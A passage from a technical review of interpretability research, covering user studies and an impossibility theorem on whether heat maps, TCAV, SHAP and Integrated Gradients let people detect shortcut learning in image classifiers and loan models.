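3. For an image of the class in question, calculate how much the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This is the dot product of v and the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations.
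4. Report the share of images for which the result is positive.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors look at to judge bone age, including the finger joints and the wrist. TCAV gave a score for each of these parts. It also gave a score for the tag, but only because the researchers had put the tag on the list.

Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's loss (its error) on a particular test image. Retraining the model without each image in turn would take far too long, so the method estimates the effect with a formula:

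influence = −(gradient of the test loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training image's loss).

The gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights, and H measures how sharply the total training loss curves. If a model has a single weight, the two gradients are −3 and −4, and H is 2, then the influence is −(−3 × −4)/2 = −6. The negative sign means that counting this training image more heavily in training would reduce the error on the test image. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the team computed them on linear models that imitated the networks' outputs.

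### What the similarity scores can show

To compare heat maps, the team used SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. Their guide to reading it is that 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made four comparisons:

- **Known shortcut:** the shortcut model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
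- **Unknown shortcut:** the shortcut model's map of an untagged image, against a normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because an overseer would have nothing unusual to notice.
- **False alarm:** a normal model's map of a tagged image, against the shortcut model's map of that image. A high score is bad.
- **False alarm, ideal map:** a normal model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map. A high score is again bad, because the normal model ignores the tag.

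The table gives the scores for the tag. "Three methods" means plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which scored much alike.

| Images | Method | Known shortcut | Unknown shortcut | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Three methods | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Hands | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
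| Knees | Three methods | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Knees | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Three methods | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The shortcut models' maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. This is of limited use, because anyone who already suspects the tag can paste it onto some films and compute the spurious score, which measures reliance on the tag directly, without an explanation method.

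The maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal models' maps matched the ideal tag map slightly better (0.76) than the shortcut models' maps did (0.71). So a highlighted tag was not evidence that the model relied on it, which agrees with the later watermark retest.

The paper's inference about unknown shortcuts is less well supported. By the paper's definition, a high score means an overseer would not notice anything, and only Guided Backpropagation scored high. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or barely above it according to the guide, so the two models' maps looked quite different even on untagged images. These scores are high only compared with those for unrelated natural images, which are below 0.005.

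The conclusion may still be right, for reasons that the scores don't capture. Two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much, and the table doesn't include that comparison. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. And an overseer usually has only one model, so the engineer would see a heat map of a knee without a normal model's map to compare it with.

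The blur was hard to find even for someone looking for it. Known-shortcut scores for the four attribution methods ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. However, an appendix table that appears to report the same comparison for hand X-rays gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92, which are hard to reconcile with the lower figures.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers compared only the scores for ordinary concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between shortcut models and normal ones. Adebayo and colleagues interpret this as high similarity between the models' scores, but the test may have missed a real difference.

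Given a tagged test image, influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top for a shortcut model than for a normal one, as they should. But one common check on such rankings is whether the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and shortcut models did better on this check than normal ones. Someone who looked at the classes and overlooked the tags would therefore have trusted the shortcut model more.

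### How 200 people rated the models

The team then showed dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

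| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, shortcut model | Informed, normal model | Informed, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If a median below 3 counts as rejection, uninformed people never rejected the shortcut model, and informed people rejected it only with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues read the results this way, and their reading is a fair practical warning, because a hospital that relied on uninformed reviewers with heat maps would not have stopped the model.

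The explanations still seem to have had some effect. Without them, people who had not been told about the shortcut rated both models 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still rated the normal model 4 but rated the shortcut model 3, and the paper marks the lower ratings as statistically significant. Influence functions lowered both models' ratings equally, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

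Informed TCAV users rated both the shortcut model and the normal model one point lower than uninformed TCAV users did. Telling people about possible shortcuts may have made them stricter without making them better at distinguishing the models.

These results are weak evidence, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Informed people who saw no explanations gave the shortcut model a higher median rating, 4 to 3. There is no obvious reason for that, which suggests a one-point difference can arise by chance.

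More seriously, a deployment rating doesn't measure whether someone found the shortcut. A person might lower their rating because a heat map looks messy, or notice the tag and recommend the model anyway. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

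### Asking people which features matter

Sixt and colleagues therefore asked participants directly which features a model used. They invented two animals made of eight blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody would have prior knowledge of them. The position of the legs defined the animal. When the legs were ambiguous, colour gave a further clue, since Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the animal, but only when the legs already identified it. Background and posture were unrelated to the animal.

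The team changed one feature at a time to confirm what their network had learned. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, the shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%. The last two figures are close, but changing the shape pushed the output in a consistent direction, while changing the background did not.

Of 240 participants, 192 passed the quality checks. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, with no explanation. Its five columns ran from pictures the model classified as Peekies with very high confidence to pictures it classified as Stretchies with very high confidence. Another group saw example pictures with highlighted regions showing concepts that software had found automatically.

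The remaining group saw counterfactuals, in which a picture gradually changed until the model's answer did. The researchers could produce these from the model itself because the network was invertible, so it could run backwards from its internal features to a picture. The network turns a picture x into features z and computes a score w·z + b, whose sign decides the animal. Adding α times w to the features changes the score by α(w·w). If w·w is 4 and the score is 2, then α = −1 changes the score to −2 and flips the answer. Running the network backwards from the new features gives the altered picture.

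Participants then marked each of five features as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Guessing would give 50%.

| Share of correct answers | Grid only | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
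| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

The colour result is good evidence that an explanation can help people find a subtle shortcut. Colour was the hardest feature to judge from the grid, and counterfactuals raised the share of correct answers about it by 23 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033 after correction), though the team had not planned this comparison.

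Counterfactuals also misled some people about the background, which shifted very slightly as the pictures changed. Twenty-one participants noticed the shift, and twelve of them decided the background was relevant. Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid.

People who were shown concepts did worse than they would have by guessing. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so people couldn't tell whether colour, shape or posture was responsible. In all three groups, some participants argued that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in both colours, and most of them missed the colour shortcut. A shortcut only has to be right more often than chance to be useful to a model, but people who expect a strict rule can dismiss it after a few exceptions.

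This was also an easier task than the engineer's. The questionnaire listed colour as a candidate, so participants only had to accept or reject it, while the engineer would have to think of the tag herself.

### When the explanation is clear, or even correct

One possible reason for these mixed results is that the explanations were hard to read or wrong. Some studies avoided this problem by constructing explanations instead of computing them from a model.

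In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine-learning experience to compare two models for detecting trains and buses. One had learned from wrongly labelled pictures and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples of the models' outputs, then judged which model to deploy in various settings and which was more likely to be right about new pictures. Some saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, while others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers had made with simple rules to reveal the answer.

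People who saw no explanations were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who saw oracle maps throughout. People who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout scored 48.9%, and those who saw them only with the examples scored 80.0%. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the three scores with explanations differed significantly from the score without them.

The study was too small to show that the maps don't help. The published percentages are consistent with groups of only six people, and the margins of error are around ten percentage points either way. The written answers suggest one benefit. When the researchers asked how the models differed, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one model responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people with no maps and 12.5% with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. If each group had six people, 41.7% is 5 of 12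 people and 16.7% is 1 of 6.

Im and colleagues also found a sign that maps can distract people. In another task, people predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. If the model had classed a picture as containing no train or bus, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people given no explanations, 83.3% noticed this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those shown SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Some of the people shown maps instead had theories about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of colour.

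Even when people can see that a model uses an irrelevant feature, they may not object. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, simulated an AI that classified pictures of railway trespassers as dangerous or not, and explained each decision with similar pictures from its data. These pictures all shared any feature the AI used, but varied in the features it ignored. Participants rated the AI more highly when the pictures shared something relevant, such as the person's distance from the tracks. They generally didn't mind when the pictures also shared the same irrelevant background, and sometimes they preferred it. Pictures with matching backgrounds may look like a better match. An overseer who thinks that way would approve of the wolf classifier's use of snow.

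Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct an explanation was and measured how this affected people's understanding of the AI. They generated wiggly curves, each with either an extra peak or an extra valley, and told 200 people that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. There was no real AI, and curves with the peak were simply class A while curves with the valley were class B. A heat map showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what to look for.

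The researchers shifted the highlighted stretch sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, and showed each participant one of these versions. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average share predicted correctly | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
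| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50%, so people learned almost nothing from the two least correct versions. The difference in people's accuracy between the 100% and 85% correct versions was inconclusive. Correctness did affect understanding, which is encouraging for anyone trying to make attributions more faithful. But people's accuracy was about the same at 55% and 70% correctness, which suggests that slightly improving a poor method may not help people at all.

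Even with a fully correct map, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule, and 9 named a wrong one. Those who could not name it may have learned to use the map without understanding the AI, or they may have found the pattern hard to put into words. An overseer who has to report a shortcut needs to be able to name it.

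People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group could barely predict it. Every group in Baer and colleagues' study saw a heat map, so the study can't show whether the worst maps were useless or misleading. Because the AI's rule was also the right rule for the task, the study also couldn't test whether people would recognise a bad rule when a correct explanation showed them one.

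### Methods that search for shortcuts

If people struggle to think of a shortcut, software might propose candidates. ACE, an early approach, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group as a concept, so nobody has to list the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

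*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* starts from a mistake instead of a suspicion. Its method looks for the parts of the training images that led to a wrong answer:

1. Take a test image that the model gets wrong.
2. Calculate how the model's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that image, and do the same for every training image.
3. Score each training image by the cosine similarity of the two directions of change. Training on an image with a high score should help with the test image, and training on one with a low score should make the error worse.
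4. For the images with the most extreme scores, calculate how much each pixel affects the score, and draw the result as a heat map.

In the sheep experiment described earlier, where Grad-CAM missed the planted patch, the new method picked out training pictures with the patch and highlighted the patch in its maps. When the researchers put the patch in more of the training pictures, the model relied on it more and the maps gave it more importance. This is better evidence than a single striking picture because it shows that the highlighting tracked how much the model relied on the patch. However, the experiments didn't test whether a person who knew nothing about the patch would understand what the highlighting meant.

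Newer systems try to describe possible shortcuts in words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, isolate the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions and have several AI models caption them. A language model then picks out recurring concepts for people to audit. They evaluated the system on sets of recordings with and without misleading correlations, so the tests can reveal false alarms as well as successes.

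When people are given a list of candidates, they only have to recognize a shortcut instead of discovering it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes a user study of this easier task. Its instructions explain shortcuts with the example of the wolf and the snow, then ask participants to mark concepts that seem irrelevant to the prediction. Participants therefore knew there was probably something to find. For one of the two models, the researchers had added some possibly irrelevant concepts to the list.

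*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs no data, only white-box access to the classifier. It searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier assigns strongly to a chosen class. A language model then captions 50 of these pictures and writes a report on the biases they suggest.

The words DEXTER finds can help improve a classifier. In a standard collection of celebrity faces, few of the people labelled blond are men, and an ordinary classifier of hair colour was right only 47.7% of the time on the group it handled worst. The team used DEXTER's words to identify neglected groups and retrained the classifier with extra attention to them, which raised its accuracy on the worst group to 91.3%. Some methods that used the training data did almost as well. In a separate check on 30 kinds of object, adding a visual detail from DEXTER's report to the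 image generator's prompt made the classifier recognise the object more often for 20 of them and less often for 3. This suggests that the classifier responds to most of the details.

There is much less evidence about people. The team trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced pictures, the other on pictures in which men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older. The team showed the reports to 100 people recruited online, who rated from 1 to 5 how well each report identified the presence or absence of gender bias. The average rating was about 4. But the team's questions stated which classifier was biased and that the bias was about gender, so the study measured whether the reports matched what participants had already been told.

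A reader who didn't know that the researchers had planted a gender bias would have had a harder time identifying it. The sample report on the biased classifier's older group mentions that most of the people in the generated pictures were women, but it also lists an emphasis on lighter skin, faces that look too young and stereotypes about serious expressions. The report on the balanced classifier also mentions the stereotypes about serious expressions. The reader would have to test each of these suspicions to find out which were real.

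## A proof that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can mislead about what a model uses

The experiments described so far tested particular methods on particular networks, so a different method or better settings might have succeeded. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about a family of attribution methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In the worst case, no rule for using these methods' scores to answer a question about the model does better than guessing, even if the scores are calculated exactly.

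### How the two methods calculate their scores

Both methods explain the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common baselines, such as a row of zeros, the average input, a sample of the training data or a blurred copy of an image.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. SHAP switches the features from baseline to applicant one at a time, notes how much the output changes when it switches feature j, and averages that change over every possible order:

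Φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S with j added) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, and d is the number of features. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose a loan model uses income and savings. Its score is 0.30 at the baseline, 0.50 with only income changed to the applicant's value, 0.40 with only savings changed, and 0.90 with both changed. Income adds 0.20 if it is changed first and 0.50 if it is changed second, so its attribution is the average, 0.35. Savings adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its attribution is 0.25.

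Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slope along the way:

Φ_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

The slope ∂f/∂x_j measures how fast the output changes with feature j, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If there are several baselines, the user averages the results.

The theorem requires two properties, and both methods have them. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference they are meant to explain:

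Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline).

In the loan example, 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, which is 0.90 − 0.30. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, f + g, its attributions are the sums of theirs: Φ(f + g) = Φ(f) + Φ(g). Scaling a model scales its attributions by the same factor. Both methods also give zero to any feature the model ignores.

Completeness and linearity are attractive properties, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem limits what a user can learn from methods that have them. Later papers sometimes misdescribe this result. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the two properties cannot coexist.

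### Three loan models and one applicant

Suppose a loan model has a single feature, income in thousands. The baseline income is 40, the applicant earns 60, and the lender approves scores of 0.65 or more. The table shows the scores that three possible models give at several incomes. Between those incomes, each model's score changes linearly.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
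| 40 (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60 (applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Attribution to income | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score, whichever method the lender uses. Integrated Gradients, for instance, adds up a fall of 0.20 and a rise of 0.20 in model A, and a rise and a fall of the same size in model B, so both attributions are zero.

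All three models reject the applicant. A raise to 70 would lift model A's score to 0.70 and get the loan approved, but it would cut model B's score to 0.30. Their attributions are identical, so nobody can use them to tell which of the two models the lender has. Model C's attribution is more misleading, because it is clearly positive even though a raise would lower the score.

The arithmetic in all three cases is correct. The +0.40 in model C correctly shows that the applicant scores higher than someone who earns 40. It doesn't show what would happen at 65 or 70, but a reader can easily assume that it does.

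Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had published a similar example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, using the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². It peaks at x = 1, so the output there is above the average over any spread of baselines, and the Shapley value is positive. But raising x from 1 lowers the output.

Averaging over more baselines doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the baseline is at 40 and half at 50. Model A's average baseline score is then 0.40 and model B's is 0.60, so their attributions differ, at +0.10 and −0.10. But if we change model A to score 0.70 at 40 and model B to score 0.30 there, both baseline averages become 0.50 and both attributions are zero again, even though neither model has changed near the applicant.

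### Sensitivity, specificity and the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question about the model as a hypothesis test between, for example, "the score doesn't rise if income goes up a little" (H₀) and "the score rises" (H₁). The user applies a rule h to the attributions, and h gives the probability of answering H₁. The rule can be as simple as "answer H₁ if the attribution is positive" or as elaborate as the user likes, and it can sometimes choose at random.

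They then define how good a rule is by its worst performance:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all models f for which H₀ is true,

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(Φ(f)) over all models f for which H₁ is true.

In medicine, sensitivity usually means the share of sick patients a test detects. Here it is closer to the chance of detecting the illness in the patient who is hardest to diagnose.

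Someone who ignores the attributions and answers H₁ with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 whatever probability they use, so a useful rule must have a total above 1.

The theorem applies to questions about how the output behaves when one feature moves within some range around its present value. It makes three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear.
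- The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, for example one that includes functions made of straight pieces, as in the table. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the question is about.

Under these assumptions, sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1 for every possible rule.

The idea of the proof is to build a pair like models A and B for whatever question the user asks:

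1. Pick one function that makes H₀ true within the range and another that makes H₁ true there.
2. Outside the range, bend each function up or down until the gap between the score at x and the average baseline score is the same for both. Bending them there doesn't affect the answer to the user's question.
3. By completeness, the feature now has the same attribution in both.
4. If the model has other features, add the same function of those features to both. By linearity, this adds the same amounts to both sets of attributions, so they still match.

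The rule h receives identical attributions for both models, so it must answer H₁ with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum can't exceed 1.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule h works, so a better chart, better training for the reader or a second AI that interprets the scores still couldn't recover information that the attributions don't contain.

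### Finding a shortcut and advising an applicant

An overseer looking for a shortcut tests H₀, that the model ignores a feature, against H₁, that the model uses it. SHAP gives zero to a feature the model ignores, so the rule "report a shortcut if the attribution isn't zero" never gives a false positive, and its specificity is 1. But model A depends on income, and SHAP also gives income zero, so the rule's sensitivity is 0 and in the worst case it does no better than answering "no shortcut" every time.

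The two methods can also give false alarms when the question is about one patient or applicant. Suppose the score is 0.20 for every income below 50, rises to 0.60 by 55 and then stays flat. An applicant who earns 60 gets an attribution of +0.40 for income, although a change of a few thousand either way would not affect the score.

A hospital tag on an X-ray is either there or not, so its effect can't rise and then fall as income's does in model B. If the tag simply adds a fixed amount to the score, as in the toy model at the start, its attribution against an untagged baseline is exactly that amount. But a tag can still escape if its effect depends on something else. Consider a model with these scores:

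| | No lesion | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tag | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When SHAP explains a film that has both the tag and the lesion against a baseline that has neither, it gives both features an attribution of zero. The tag raises the score by 0.40 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.40 if it is added second, and SHAP averages the two. The same holds for the lesion. Yet deleting the tag from this film would raise the score from 0.30 to 0.70, so the model does use the tag.

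Advice to a rejected applicant, known as algorithmic recourse, depends on whether raising a feature would improve or lower the applicant's score. Attributions can't show this for models A and B, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the theorem covers recourse in general. An explanation of the rejection compares the applicant with a baseline, while advice about the next application requires knowing what the model would output if the applicant's features changed. With model C, a lender who based advice on the explanation would harm the applicant.

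### Models and methods that escape

The theorem is about the worst model in a class, and it doesn't estimate how often trained models behave like A, B or C. A real credit model's output might rise steadily with income almost everywhere, in which case the sign of an attribution would usually be a good guide. But a reader who relies on the sign is using outside knowledge about the model that the attributions can't confirm.

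Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that attributions can have the wrong sign on average, not just for a few unlucky inputs. For example, suppose the score is 0.40 at the baseline income of 40,000. Over each additional 10,000 of income, it falls by 0.02 across the first 9,000 and then climbs by 0.07 across the last 1,000. Everyone who earns more than 50,000 scores above 0.40 and gets a positive attribution for income, but at nine in ten of those incomes a small raise lowers the score.

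The proof doesn't apply to simple models because they are too constrained for this kind of construction. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average baseline. With an income of 60 thousand, a baseline of 40 thousand and an attribution of 0.20, the weight must be 0.01 per thousand, so the reader can calculate the effect of any raise. The proof also doesn't apply to models whose score only ever rises or only ever falls with income, at least for questions about direction. If such a model gives a higher score at 60 thousand than at 40 thousand, a raise can't lower the score.

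Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, quantify what happens in between. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that give zero to ignored features. For a smooth model, such a method's attributions equal

slope × (distance from the baseline) + a remainder.

Under a mild further condition, the remainder is at most a constant times M, the model's maximum curvature. For a linear model, M is zero, so the remainder is too. For model B with its corners slightly rounded, the slope at 60 is −0.02 per thousand and the distance is 20, so the first term is −0.40. The attribution is roughly zero, so the remainder must be about +0.40, as large as the first term.

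They conclude that completeness and the rule about ignored features are together too restrictive, and they propose keeping only linearity. They build attributions for complicated models from attributions for very simple ones. In the simplest version, a feature's attribution is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. Income's attribution is then 0.50 in both model A and model B, so dropping completeness doesn't by itself let a user tell the models apart.

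Plain gradients are not complete, and they do distinguish the two models, with a slope of +0.02 per thousand in A and −0.02 in B. But they describe only the effects of very small changes. If the score rose until 60.5 and then fell steeply, the slope at 60 would be positive, but a raise to 70 would still lower the score. So a gradient that correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change to one pixel can be wrong about the effect of removing a whole watermark.

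Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether the theorem covers a variant called conditional SHAP. Ordinary SHAP combines the applicant's values with baseline values even if the combination is unrealistic, whereas conditional SHAP fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods give the same result only when the features are independent. With only one feature, they are the same, so models A, B and C are counterexamples for both.

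When features are correlated, conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model never reads, because that feature helps predict one that the model does read. Some people want this from an audit for hidden discrimination, but it makes the explanation a poor guide to what the model uses. Kumar and colleagues also show that the result depends on how many duplicate columns the data has. If feature A changes the expected output by nothing on its own and by 0.60 once B is known, its attribution is 0.30. If a feature C that is always identical to B is added, A's attribution rises to 0.40, although the model's outputs on real data don't change.

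A dishonest developer can exploit the ordinary version's unrealistic combinations. Kumar and colleagues describe models that discriminate illegally against real applicants but behave differently on the artificial inputs that a common SHAP algorithm uses, so the explanations look fair. Step 2 of the proof similarly changes the model only on inputs that the user's question doesn't cover.

### Later theorems and objections

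Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem starts from a specific question, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether an explanation narrows down the model at all. They start with every model the user thinks possible and keep only those that give the right output for one input. Then they keep only those that would also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the complexity of the set, measured by how well the models in it could fit random labels.

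By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions applied to any input. The SHAP values for an applicant depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep tree can have almost any outputs elsewhere and still produce the same SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a maximum depth for the tree.

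Plain gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have any slope at one point and any value a tiny distance away. They become informative if the user knows limits on the slope and on how fast it changes. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such limits, or guarantee that an explanation stays nearly the same throughout a region around the input.

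However, an explanation that is informative in this sense may still not answer the user's question. Suppose applicants fall equally into four income bands. One decision tree of depth two scores the bands 0.50, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, from lowest to highest, and another scores them 0.50, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Both average 0.50, so an applicant in the third band gets a SHAP value of zero from either tree, yet moving up a band would raise the first tree's score and lower the second's. Günther and colleagues' negative results are therefore strong evidence against relying on explanations of complex models, but their positive results offer only limited reassurance.

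Caraker and colleagues proved a theorem about ranking features across retrained models. If two features are strongly correlated, retraining a model with a different random seed can produce an equally good model that relies more on the other feature. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of the models, unless it ranks the two features as tied. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, be stable under retraining and order every pair of features. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

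The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over about 25 retrained models and to report ties where the data can't separate two features. This suits someone who wants to know which features matter for a prediction problem, but an overseer needs to know what one deployed model uses. If that model relies on a shortcut and 24 retrained versions don't, the average could hide the shortcut.

Other critics object to what SHAP counts as importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it is never necessary to keep or change that prediction, and gives an example in which such a feature has a positive Shapley value. A feature can be irrelevant to one prediction and matter for others, so the example doesn't contradict the rule that ignored features get zero. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé,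 Huang and Marques-Silva want to replace SHAP with symbolic methods, which derive explanations by formal logic.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem seems to have drawn no published rebuttal. Defenders of attribution tend to argue more generally. For example, Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism". It accepts many criticisms of these methods, including that nobody knows what a perfect attribution looks like, but treats them mostly as guidance for research. This is a fair defence of using SHAP to get ideas about a model, but a weaker defence of using it to certify that a model ignores something, because that certification has to hold even in the worst case.

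### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define what they want to know and then evaluate the model repeatedly to find out. To tell models A and B apart, the lender can enter an income of 70 and see whether the score goes up or down. This takes one query and no access to the model's internals. SHAP queries the model many times but then reduces the results to one number per feature, which can hide the answer.

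They also ran experiments on eight datasets and concluded that, once the question is defined, this simple approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods. The experiments matter because the theorem alone doesn't show that attributions do badly on ordinary data.

A made-up example shows how many queries a search might need. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any income between 40 and 80 would move an applicant's score by at least 0.01. The auditor knows that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per thousand. If the score is off by 0.02 at some income, it must be off by at least 0.01 for half a thousand on either side, which is a stretch of one thousand, or 2.5% of the range. The chance that n random queries include at least one in that stretch is

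1 − (1 − 0.025)^n.

With 100 queries, the chance of detecting the change is 92%. If the change is at the edge of the range, only half the stretch lies inside the range, and the chance drops to 72%. Using 41 evenly spaced queries, a thousand apart, is certain to detect the change. A model whose score never moves by 0.01 can't produce a false alarm.

Without the assumption about how fast the score can change, the model could behave strangely between any two queries, and no finite number of queries would be enough. The auditor also needs far more queries when features interact. If the change appears only when each of three features falls within a particular 2.5% of its range, random queries find it once in 64,000 tries on average, and the auditor needs about 162,000 queries for a 92% chance of finding it.

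Checking someone else's explanations can also take many queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an outside auditor, or a group of users, who collect a provider's decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent with one another. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. Auditors can avoid part of this work by querying the model's behaviour directly, because they then don't have to establish whether the explanations are honest. Auditors have done this with stroke-prediction models.

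Direct queries are therefore a good way to test a suspicion, and better supported for that purpose than SHAP or Integrated Gradients. But like edits to a picture, they require someone to have the suspicion first.

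## Clinicians and the public shown explanations of biased models

A doctor deciding whether to follow a diagnostic model's prediction usually sees only that prediction for one patient, perhaps with a heat map, and can't query the model dozens of times to find out what it uses. In one large experiment, hospital clinicians became much less accurate when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models, and heat maps that exposed the bias did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. In another experiment, accurate but irrelevant details made people more willing to agree with a model that discriminated by race and gender. Explanations have improved decisions in some studies, but mostly when the model's advice was right.

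### Heat maps from a model that went by age

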